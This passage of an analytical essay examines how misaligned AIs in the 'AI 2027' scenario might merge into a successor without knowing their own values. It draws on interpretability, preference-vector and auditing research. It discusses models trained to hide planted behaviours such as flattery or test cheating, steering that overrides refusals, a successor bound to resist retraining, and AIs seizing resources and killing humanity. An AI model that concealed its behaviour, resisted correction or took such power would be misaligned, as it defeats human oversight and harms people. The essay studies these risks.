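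Language models seem to be similar. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, since they can do different jobs. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of these outputs have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. The percentages depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

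Later studies support much of it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations each time the model ran, its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. However, some neurons had several unrelated functions.

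In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron activates for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Months before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from neurons can be as compact as those built from a sparse autoencoder's features.

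These findings weaken the idea that a network is too tangled to read piece by piece, and with it Culp's guess about exponential growth. If an AI can read most neurons one at a time, a network with twice as many neurons should take roughly twice as long to read. That can still be a lot of reading. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needs per word or piece of a word to keep its error within the same 2.9 percent limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons.

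Some experts are unconvinced that the new view changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the leading models. Most neurons could still be readable despite that figure, because few people have yet read them or worked out how they act together.

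A drive is also likely to involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A drive that affects thousands of decisions is probably spread at least as widely. Knowing what each neuron represents may therefore not be enough to describe the drive, just as someone can understand every word of the tax code and still not know what a particular family owes, because the answer depends on how dozens of rules combine.

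A complete list of an AI's drives might therefore require something close to a complete account of its network. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for such an account in the long term. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a substantial move towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. The change reflects how urgent those problems are, and doesn't imply that a full account is impossible. But it means one of the leading groups is no longer putting most of its effort into the kind of knowledge a merger might need.

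### Preferences as directions inside a model

An AI might be able to separate out a preference without tracing it through every neuron involved. At each stage of processing, a model's activity is a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many traits seem to correspond to directions in that space. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how researchers find the direction for a character trait, which they call a persona vector. They use a written description of the trait to generate one set of responses that show it and another set that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activity in the two sets. Adding it to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

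Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used a similar idea to come closer to Dai's judge than anyone else has so far. They showed the open model Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and let it choose which one to do. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task. They then looked for a formula that could predict the utility from the model's internal activity when it had just finished reading the task:

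predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the list of numbers that describes the activity, w is an equally long list of weights, and b is a constant. The prediction is the sum of each number in x times its matching weight, plus b. Gilg and colleagues call w the preference vector. The predicted and measured utilities had a correlation of 0.87 (1 would be perfect) on tasks that they hadn't used to find the vector, and 0.83 on whole topics that they had left out. In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.87.

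The vector could also change what Gemma chose. Adding it to the activity for one task in a pair and subtracting it from the activity for the other made Gemma pick the first task about 99 percent of the time. Reversing the signs lowered that to about 1 percent. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

This is good evidence that a model can contain something like a score that guides its choices, and that researchers can find it without asking the model to describe its values. It doesn't show that they can take the score out, because the formula needs x, and the network has to do a great deal of processing to produce x. A successor that inherited only w would have nothing to apply it to. It would also need much of the parent's network, or a reliable way to translate its own activity into the parent's.

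The score also depends on the role the model is playing. In Gemma's normal role as an assistant, the formula scored harmless tasks an average of 4.52 points higher than harmful ones. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher. They found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the roles. Before a merger, somebody would have to decide which role a parent should play when it acts as a judge.

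Other results from the same experiments show that preferences may be hard to separate from other things a model has learned. The preference vector also distinguished true statements from false ones, and pushing the model along it could override its refusals of harmful requests. Gilg and colleagues think the result on truth suggests that the vector represents a general sense of good and bad, but a sceptic could conclude that the model's preferences are mixed up with its knowledge. In Qwen, pushing along the vector did not control choices as it had in Gemma. Several very different vectors could also predict preferences on familiar kinds of tasks. That would matter for a successor, because vectors that predict the same preferences about everyday requests might predict different ones about what to do with a solar system.

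Such a direction may also be difficult to move to another network. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the direction that best detects a concept with the one that best changes a model's behaviour, for truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment. The two differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The study also translated directions from one model to another, using a mapping fitted on neutral text. The detecting direction kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance possible in the new model. In 11 of 12 pairs of models, the direction for changing behaviour kept less of its effect. Consensus-1 would have to act on its parents' values as well as recognise them, so it would need the directions that change behaviour, which were harder to move.

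### From one planted goal to a full list of drives

Persona vectors start from a trait that someone has already named, but Agent-4 may have drives that it doesn't know about. Research on auditing is closer to its situation, because auditors have to discover what a model is doing without being told. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way that training rewarded it and to conceal this objective, then asked four human teams to investigate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective.

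Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind. They built 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI investigator, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

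With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best extra tool, which used another model to write the openings of many different texts for the model under investigation to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Tools for examining the network's internals improved results with some models and worsened them with others. In one case, such a tool identified features for the format of competitive programming problems. This was a strong clue, because the model was cheating on programming tests, but the investigator usually failed to work out what it meant.

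Two AIs planning an honest merger would have an easier task in some ways. Neither would be hiding anything, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their models readily admitted to the planted behaviour before they were trained not to. A superintelligence would also be a far better investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well Agent-4 would do.

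But the task was much smaller than the one Agent-4 faces. The auditors knew there was something to find, and they could stop once they found it. Agent-4 has no list of its drives to check against, so when a search turns up nothing new, it can't tell whether it has found everything or missed something. The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to see. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a network, whereas drives that develop over long, varied training may be more diffuse.

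Auditors can often compare a model with the version from before someone planted a hidden behaviour in it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this neuron by neuron in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, and the comparison helped reveal hidden behaviours. Agent-4 could compare itself with saved copies of Agent-3 in the same way. It would learn what training had changed but would still have to work out how much each change mattered to it.

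Finding all of an AI's drives is much harder than finding one. Suppose that Agent-4 has twenty drives and a method that independently finds each with a probability of 95 percent. The chance that it finds all twenty is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. It then needs to know the drives' relative strengths. Twenty drives form 190 pairs that might conflict, and which drive in a pair is stronger may depend on the situation. For example, one of the planted behaviours in AuditBench was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. A single number for how much that model likes to please people would poorly describe its behaviour towards either group.

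### Averaging two networks

Two AIs could try to avoid the whole problem by combining their networks without reading them. What a network does depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. If two networks have the same structure, one can take each weight in the first and average it with the weight in the same position in the second:

merged weight = λ × (weight in A) + (1 − λ) × (weight in B)

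The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much A counts, so it looks like a bargaining weight. *Rewarded soups* (2023) used this method to average the weights of models tuned on different rewards. Varying the proportions efficiently produced a range of compromises in which no reward could go up without another going down. This didn't require finding out how either network represented what it had learned to pursue.

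Sheshadri and colleagues used a related method to build their test models. They trained one set of added weights to give a model its planted behaviour and another to stop the model admitting to it, then summed the two. The combined models showed the behaviour and mostly did not admit to it. However, the second set was trained with the first already in place, so the two had a chance to adapt to each other that two AIs from rival companies would not have had.

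Averaging generally works only on networks with a common ancestor, because different networks can use different neurons for the same job. Suppose two tiny networks score plans by adding a point for every laboratory and subtracting one for every rubbish dump, so they give every plan the same score. Each has two neurons. In one network the first neuron counts laboratories and the second counts dumps, and in the other the order is reversed.

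| Network | What neuron 1 counts | Its effect on the score | What neuron 2 counts | Its effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Laboratories | +1 | Rubbish dumps | −1 |
| B | Rubbish dumps | −1 | Laboratories | +1 |
| Average | Half of each | 0 | Half of each | 0 |

The averaged network gives every plan a score of zero, even though A and B have identical preferences. If A and B had both started as copies of one trained network, the same neuron would probably have continued to represent laboratories in both, and averaging them would have worked.

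This makes DeepCent's theft of Agent-2's weights in *AI 2027* somewhat important. If the American and Chinese AIs both descend from Agent-2, averaging their weights might have worked soon after the theft. It looks much less promising by the time of the merger, because both sides have trained their AIs much further and Agent-4 has rewritten its circuits into something more like program code to make Agent-5. Any given part of Agent-5 may no longer have a corresponding weight in DeepCent-2.

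The AIs could try to match their neurons by function before averaging them. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, this should be easier than researchers once expected. But the AIs would then be reading their networks after all, and matching would work only for functions that both networks perform in a similar way. Drives that only one AI has, which are the ones they most need to bargain over, would have no match.

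Even when averaging works, the parent AIs need some way to tell whether the result is a fair compromise. *Rewarded soups* used chosen rewards, so it could measure how well a merged model did on each. Two AIs that had never written down their values would have to watch what the merged network chose and judge whether they liked it, and they could do this only in the situations they thought to test.

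## The view that AIs can merge before they know their values

Two AIs that can't extract their values from their networks could store complete copies of themselves and build a successor with instructions to protect both parents' interests, find out later what each parent wants, and provide it. Nobody would have to separate a parent's values from everything else it has learned, and neither parent would have to list its drives in a hurry.

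People make similar arrangements for children. A couple can set up a trust for their baby daughter without knowing whether she will want to study medicine or open a bakery. The trustee can start work the same day, with instructions to invest the money, pay for what she needs and hand over the rest when she is old enough to decide.

Agent-4 does much the same when it gives Agent-5 the deferred goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the details are "to be figured out along the way".

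### Whose wishes Consensus-1 serves

By the time of the merger, Consensus-1 serves the interests of Agent-5 and its Chinese equivalent. Agent-5 serves Agent-4, and Agent-4 wants whatever it will endorse once it has finished reflecting on its values. On the American side, Consensus-1's purpose therefore depends on values that Agent-4 has not yet worked out.

In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the Agent-4 collective and its Chinese counterpart to the "Conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's essay *The Abolition of Man*, people who can shape all later generations as they please. Agent-4 has that kind of power through its successors, but it doesn't yet know how it would want to use it.

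Each step also leaves room for misunderstanding. If Consensus-1 adopts Agent-5's goal literally, it will keep Agent-4 safe and free to develop. If it serves what Agent-4 wanted when it built Agent-5, it will start building laboratories. If it serves what Agent-4 would endorse after reflection, it will avoid doing anything irreversible until it knows what that is. In the story, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth by 2035, which fits the second reading best, unless Agent-4 finished its reflection at a point the story doesn't describe.

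### Where the idea comes from

Researchers first developed deferred goals for human benefit. They wanted to know what goal people could safely give a superintelligence while still confused about what they want.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), starts with a man called Fred who must choose between two boxes, one containing a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

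In a harder case, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could look inside Fred's mind might find that his real motive is hatred, but that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. If the AI worked out what Fred would want with less hatred, it would find that he wouldn't want Steve dead. Agent-4's soul-searching is the same kind of task.

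Yudkowsky proposed doing this for all of humanity. A superintelligence would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had matured further together. It would then act on the wishes they turned out to share, which he called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. Nick Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010), a later paper with the same main title as Yudkowsky's, recommends this approach as an alternative to programming a particular moral theory into an AI, because choosing that route would raise many philosophical and ethical difficulties.

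Yudkowsky's objection to a fixed list of values applies well to an AI with messy drives. He estimated that human psychology contains hundreds of drives. Even if programmers managed to give an AI rough versions of ten of them, it would ignore the others and might, for instance, keep people safe by taking away their freedom.

He also suggested three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is.
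- Muddle is how much it contradicts itself. Someone who would refuse a banana if she had one, and complain if she didn't, has a muddled volition about bananas.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called proposals of this kind indirect normativity. He presents it as a response to the possibility that we don't know what we truly want or what is in our interest. The designers describe a process for finding values instead of listing them. The entry *Indirect normativity* in a wiki on effective altruism gives the example of a process that works out what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

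Designers can give an AI the goal of carrying out such a process and then satisfying the result, or only the goal of satisfying whatever the process would produce. The second seems better because the AI then has reason to run the process only as far as it needs the answer. An AI that valued the process for its own sake might fill a galaxy with computers devoted to reflection.

The computer scientist Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make the idea mathematically precise. He imagined an emulation of a human mind with enormous resources for thinking. The emulated person eventually decides on some values, and the AI's goal is to satisfy them. Nobody has to run the emulation, because it only defines the goal, much as "the digit of pi in the googolth decimal place" defines a number that nobody has worked out. The AI can act on its best guess and improve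 the guess over time. Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution to controlling AI, but it was the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

Part of this would be easier for two AIs than for people. Christiano's definition requires an exact mathematical description of a human mind, which nobody has. A neural network is already a mathematical object, so an AI can provide an exact description of itself by copying its own files.

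### What the charter would have to settle

Before handing over their resources, the parent AIs would have to agree on the successor's founding instructions, or charter. "Do what both parents want" wouldn't be enough, because it leaves several questions open.

The charter needs to specify which version of each parent counts. Agent-4 keeps running after it builds Agent-5, and its collective changes quickly. If the charter refers to whatever Agent-4 wants at the time, the successor could satisfy it by turning Agent-4 into something easier to please. Using a dated, stored copy prevents this, but it might preserve a version that Agent-4 would later have considered immature.

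The snapshot must also include more than a model's weights. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the weights of the earlier Agent-2 at about 2.5 terabytes, which would fit on one hard drive. But "Agent-4" names a collective, so its snapshot would also need the copies' shared memories and some record of how they work together. Yudkowsky raised a similar problem about babies. If an AI extrapolated only a six-month-old's mind, the result might be a strange super-infant instead of an adult, because the plan for becoming an adult is in the child's genes and parents, not in its mind. A single copy of Agent-4 that reflected alone might similarly develop into something the collective wouldn't recognise.

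The parents then have to decide how the reflection should go. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, describes three ways to improve a mind before asking what it wants. It can learn more facts, consider more arguments and understand itself better, perhaps with more self-control. The article concedes that self-control raises the question of which parts of a mind should control the others. That question is most of the problem for Agent-4, because if its curiosity conflicts with its taste for approval, giving it more self-control means strengthening one drive against the other.

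The parents also have to choose between reflecting separately and reflecting together. Yudkowsky wanted to imagine people growing together, because real people influence each other. Two AIs that reflected together might agree on more and have less to compromise about. But the more persuasive one might talk the other out of values the other would have kept if it had reflected alone.

Whoever runs the reflection may benefit from a particular outcome. Suppose the successor runs it and is scored on how fully it satisfies Agent-4's final values. The successor expects to score 90 out of 100 if Agent-4 decides it mainly wants particle colliders, but only 40 if Agent-4 decides it mainly wants to find alien life. The successor can then gain 50 points by choosing reading material that leads Agent-4 to favor colliders over finding alien life.

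*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) establishes when agents that learn their values have a motive to influence what they learn, and describes an "indifferent" agent that has no such motive. One way to make the successor indifferent would be to add 50 points to its score whenever Agent-4 chooses alien life. The successor would then expect 90 points whatever Agent-4 chose, and would gain nothing by interfering. But it would also lose nothing if an accident changed Agent-4's conclusion, so something else would have to protect Agent-4's reflection from accidents.

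Deferring a question also works only if someone eventually does the thinking. Yudkowsky warned that if people relied on their extrapolated volitions for answers, they might one day ask a question and learn that they had no way to answer it except by asking. Agent-4 could end up in a similar circle if it put off examining its values because a more capable successor could do it better, while the successor waited for Agent-4's conclusions.

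Until the answers arrive, the successor needs rules about what it may do. Gathering resources is useful for almost any goal, but using them is riskier. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI should keep options open where it can't predict what people will want, and should need much more certainty to bring something about than to prevent it. In his example, our distant descendants will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. This would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake today. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI should leave the question open and ask its programmers, or shut itself down, rather than guess. Consensus-1 has no programmers it would listen to, but it could ask a stored parent.

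The parents' conclusions may still conflict. Yudkowsky didn't want to settle conflicts among people by counting how many were on each side, and thought that a strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent. Arbital also mentions Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each side has a limited amount of influence and can use more of it on the decisions that matter most to it. In a merger, each parent's total influence could match its bargaining weight. This would reduce the need for a common scale of utility, because each parent would show how much it cared about a decision by how much influence it used.

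Any such bargaining needs a rule for what happens if the sides fail to agree, and a bad rule can be disastrous. In Bostrom's original version, the fallback was to pick one participant at random as dictator. In a 2023 note on the same page, Yudkowsky agreed with a critic, Thomas Cederborg, that this gives too much power to anyone who wants to ruin things for everyone else. Suppose 1 percent of participants would create a hell for the others, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everyone else, the fallback is worth at most:

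0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

An empty universe, worth 0, would be better. The 1 percent could therefore demand all the resources in return for not creating hell, and the others would be better off accepting.

Nothing in AI 2027 suggests that either parent wants to ruin the other's plans. But parents that put off working out their values can't be sure that neither does when they sign the charter. A safer fallback would give each parent a protected share of the resources, whatever its values turn out to be.

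Finally, the parents have to state in the charter when reflection ends. They could choose a date, or the point at which further thought barely changes the results, though that point may never come. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on using AI to help people flourish, departs from Yudkowsky's proposal partly because it doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint.

The parents might also want to inspect the result before it takes effect. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the outcome and could only approve or reject it. He would have allowed the programmers about three attempts at defining the procedure. Choosing among three outcomes would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future. Choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits, and he thought they should be extremely reluctant to go that far. Two AIs would need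 a similar limit, because a parent that could keep rejecting results until it liked one would in effect be choosing the result.

The merging AIs would also need a way to amend the charter. Yudkowsky proposed detailed rules for balancing people's wishes, but worried in the same essay that such rules would be hard to replace if changing them also required a compromise. If only two AIs merged under that requirement, either could block any improvement.

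### A successor that only enforces a treaty

Kokotajlo and colleagues also mention, in their appendix on coordination, that the successor could be bound to obey an agreed treaty instead of carrying out a compromise between its parents' interests. This happens in the scenario's other ending, "slowdown", in which OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and develops an aligned superintelligence called Safer-4. In July 2028 DeepCent-2, which is still misaligned, secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. The Americans are stronger, so Safer-4 gets property rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. The two AIs then design a Consensus-1 whose main purpose is to enforce the treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it.

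This Consensus-1 has to know where each side's property begins and what neither side may do to the other, but not what either side will eventually do with its share. Safer-4's own superiors haven't worked that out. Earlier in 2028, the committee that oversees it wonders whether the AI should balance everyone's interests, who "everyone" is, and what balancing interests means. The committee mostly avoids these questions, and this doesn't prevent the treaty. Around 2030, AIs are still reflecting on the meaning of existence as people prepare to leave the solar system.

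A treaty still requires some self-knowledge, because each side has to decide what to give up. DeepCent-2 doesn't care much about what happens to Earth, so it lets Safer-4 do almost anything there, and it agrees to the overthrow of the Chinese government in exchange for an extra few percent of the resources. If it later realised that it valued Earth as a source of irreplaceable information, it would have to negotiate to regain the control it had given up, and Safer-4 might refuse. The two sides could also disagree about the treaty's wording, such as whether it counts as an attack if one side builds a ring of mirrors that dims the sunlight reaching the other's solar panels.

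Even so, AIs that don't know their own values have good reason to prefer a treaty to a full merger. They can divide the resources first, and each can then use a deferred goal within its own share. If one side's reflection goes badly, the other keeps its share. The AIs lose some of the efficiency that Alexander expected from a values handshake, but they can recover part of it by trading.

### Why agreement may be easier before the answers are known

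The best argument for a deferred merger is that two parties may agree on a procedure more easily while they don't know which of them it will favour. Arbital gives the example of two scientists, one who believes the mass of an electron is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and one who believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Each would object to an AI that assumed the other's figure, and both would dislike a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams. But they might happily build an AI that weighs the evidence and accepts whatever it implies, and they would agree to this more easily before the AI had produced an answer.

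Yudkowsky makes a related argument by imagining terrorists who are building a superintelligence and are careful enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an enemy who was building one. He would ignore advice to follow their scripture. The only advice he might accept is to build something that can correct errors he doesn't know he is making, and they realise that they should follow this advice too.

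Two AIs can find it easier to agree on a charter before they know their values. Suppose an asteroid is worth 10 to the AI that turns out to need it more and 4 to the other, measured by the computing power each would give up for it. Neither knows which one it will be, and the chances are even. If the charter gives the asteroid to the needier AI, each expects half of 10, or 5. If the charter assigns it by coin toss, each has half a chance at something worth 7 on average, or 3.5. Both therefore prefer the first rule. Once they know which AI is needier, the other one expects nothing from the first rule and 2 from the coin toss, so it will hold out for the coin toss.

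The comparison with the scientists has limits. An electron has one mass, so a good procedure can show that one scientist was wrong. Agent-4 and DeepCent-2 may each learn exactly what they want and still want different things. They could use a procedure to find out what they disagree about, but they would still need bargaining weights to settle it.

The AIs also know something about their own values. Agent-4 knows that its drives favour research and power. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 can already say that it wants power, computing resources and certain kinds of information. An AI that suspected its final values would need an unusual amount of matter would push for rules that divide resources according to need. Agent-4 and DeepCent-2 would therefore agree most easily if they merged early, while their guesses about their own values were still poor.

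### Choosing a procedure already takes values

A charter can't be neutral between all the values the parents might turn out to have. Yudkowsky conceded a version of this when he wrote, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." To ask people what procedure they would prefer, an AI already needs a procedure that works reasonably well. He thought that different reasonable starting points might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. He could accept this as long as people ended up somewhere good to live, but two rival AIs dividing the universe would probably be harder to satisfy.

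Agent-4's drives might conflict over the charter itself. Its drive towards knowledge would favour a long reflection with many experiments, while its drive towards power might favour a short one so that expansion could begin sooner. Its taste for approval might favour a process in which evaluators grade its conclusions. Agent-4 would have to rank its drives to choose among these processes, and it had hoped to postpone that ranking.

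Defenders of deferral can reply that the ranking only needs to be good enough to get started. If the first procedure can find its own faults and replace itself, early mistakes may matter less over time. For example, a procedure that relied too much on approval might detect that its evaluators were easy to fool and give them less weight. But it would treat this as a fault only if it already put accuracy above approval. Deferral therefore reduces how much the parents have to know about their values at the start, but they still need to know something about them.

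Another way to limit the damage is to exempt some rules from the reflection. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI should align with, objects that Yudkowsky's approach requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation. It proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, arguing that nearly any goals depend on these to succeed. The standard applies whatever the result of an extrapolation. An AI following Yudkowsky's proposal might deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity would approve, but the minimum standard would rule this out.

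Two merging AIs could adopt similar rules without knowing their final values. They could require the successor to keep accurate records and never alter a parent's snapshot. These rules are useful for almost any values the parents might have, so they should be among the easiest parts of the charter to agree on.

### What happens to the parents

A successor can't consult a parent that no longer exists. Kokotajlo and colleagues never mention a stored copy of either parent in the race ending. In the slowdown ending, the replacement chips can run only Consensus-1, so even a perfectly preserved parent couldn't run on them.

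The parents could solve this by setting aside a few sealed computers. Or the successor could study a stored parent and estimate what it would conclude, as in Christiano's proposal, but then the parent couldn't object if the successor got it wrong. Yudkowsky thought that a person acting on a friend's behalf should defer to the friend's considered disagreement. He allowed a superintelligence to look further ahead, but the further it looks, the harder it is for anyone to tell a wise conclusion from a mistake. A running copy of Agent-4 could at least ask about a surprising result.

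A running copy would also worry DeepCent-2, because Agent-4 might reflect for a century and conclude that the merger was a bad bargain, even if it entered the merger honestly. DeepCent-2 would therefore want the copy isolated from anything it could use to gain power. But Agent-4 wants its collective to grow and flourish in its own way, and an isolated copy kept for consultation does neither. If Agent-4's settled values turn out to include its own freedom to grow, the isolation will have frustrated those values the whole time the copy was working them out.

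### Irreversible acts

A trustee who sells the family farm at a fair price has protected the daughter's wealth, but that won't help her much if she grows up wanting to farm that land. A successor AI can make the same mistake on a much larger scale by destroying something the original AIs later find they value. The scenario "AI 2027" describes a successor, Consensus-1, that kills nearly all of humanity in mid-2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

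A reader on LessWrong, an online forum, argued that killing humans and engineering replacements looks almost like a mistake from Agent-4's own point of view. Agent-4 still had a lot to work out about its values when it built Agent-5, and its eventual utopia includes human-like creatures. If it wanted something like humans around, it would have been more efficient to take power from the existing ones and keep them alive. A successor that was really aligned with Agent-4 shouldn't do something Agent-4 would regret after careful thought.

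The scenario's authors replied that they were very uncertain, and that Agent-4 could quite plausibly care enough about existing people to keep almost all of them alive, though in strange and powerless lives. They added that some values would favour the killing, since an AI that simply added up value across the universe might accept it to speed up industrial growth very slightly and so reach more galaxies.

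This is a reasonable answer about what Agent-4 might conclude, but it doesn't answer the objection that Consensus-1 may be acting before Agent-4 has concluded anything. If either conclusion is plausible, Consensus-1 should avoid the act that rules one out, unless waiting would mean losing a great deal. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that it wouldn't. They explain that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, because if it started to colonise space a few years later, it would lose only a tiny fraction of what it could reach. By 2030 humans have no realistic chance of stopping the AIs, so Consensus-1 could have left them some land while Agent-4 made up its mind.

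Consensus-1 has its robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival", and it keeps the genomes of animals and plants. A footnote suggests that "arguably" only a few people actually died. If Agent-4 later decided that it wanted humans, Consensus-1 might be able to bring many of them back. This is much better for Agent-4 than destroying this information, and it fits Yudkowsky's advice to preserve things that one might later value.

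But the scans are only a partial answer. They preserve what Consensus-1 thought worth recording, and a later Agent-4 might care about something else, such as an uninterrupted living culture. It might also conclude that a revived copy isn't the person who died. And if it came to think that killing people was wrong in itself, reviving them wouldn't change the fact that its successor had killed them.

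The same problem applies to the rest of the planet. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that if Earth is special to Agent-4, Consensus-1 can preserve it and mine Mercury and the asteroids instead. In their scenario, Consensus-1 has rebuilt Earth's surface by 2035 anyway. A charter could have prevented this with a fixed rule against destroying anything unique until both parents had finished reflecting. The parents could have agreed on this rule without knowing what they would eventually want from the planet.

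## The view that there may be no settled values to find

A charter that makes Consensus-1 wait for Agent-4 to finish reflecting assumes that the reflection will have one result. The trustee makes a similar assumption in waiting for the baby daughter to grow up and say what she wants. But a different school or best friend might give her different ambitions, and neither set would be wrong. If Agent-4's reflection could reach several different results, or never end, an instruction to serve its settled values would not tell Consensus-1 what to do.

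In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this problem for human beings. He starts from a view that had been his best guess, that people should value whatever an idealised version of themselves would value. The view is easy to apply to Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips!" into a slot in its design. They could make Clippy cleverer and then check the slot to confirm that it still wanted paperclips. Human beings have no such slot, so idealisation has to turn a jumble of beliefs, habits and wishes into a coherent set of values. Nobody can check whether the process distorted a person's real values, because on this view the result of the process determines what those values are.

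Agent-4 has a kludgy mess of drives and no slot, so it faces the same problem.

### Advice from a better-informed self

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a better-informed version of a person could tell that person what is good for them. Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want if he were in Lonnie's place, because the two have different needs. Lonnie-Plus already has all the information, for instance, so he doesn't need more.

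Lonnie is an easy case because he already wants to feel better and is wrong only about how to do it, much as Yudkowsky's Fred was wrong about which box held the diamond. Agent-4 is unsure about its ends as well as its means, which makes a difficulty that Railton mentions in a footnote more serious. Giving someone that much information may change the interests we are trying to measure. Railton didn't think this made the interests unreal, since even asking people what they prefer can affect their answers, but he thought it called for caution.

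David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary by the blogger gwern, reconstructs the argument. To compare two lives, the advisor has to know what each is like, and may be able to know some lives only by living them. But living one life can prevent the advisor from learning what another is like. A woman who has been a concert pianist for forty years can't find out what it is like to hear a piano for the first time at sixty. Perhaps the advisor could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but someone who remembers a thousand lives at once has a new perspective too, and may judge each life quite differently from the person who lived it.

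An AI could carry out this procedure literally. Agent-4 could have one copy spend a century on mathematics and another spend a century running particle colliders, and each might end up preferring its own work. If Agent-4 then pooled their memories, it would create a third mind that might prefer something else. All three would be well informed, so being well informed wouldn't determine which one's preferences represented Agent-4's values.

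Gwern replies that Sobel's argument depends on an advisor who never makes a mistake. People compare lives all the time without meeting that standard. One commenter adds that a good theory can leave some pairs of lives unranked, just as a good definition of baldness doesn't specify the exact number of hairs. Philosophers still disagree about this. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports a version of the approach, while Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's version can't do everything he wanted it to.

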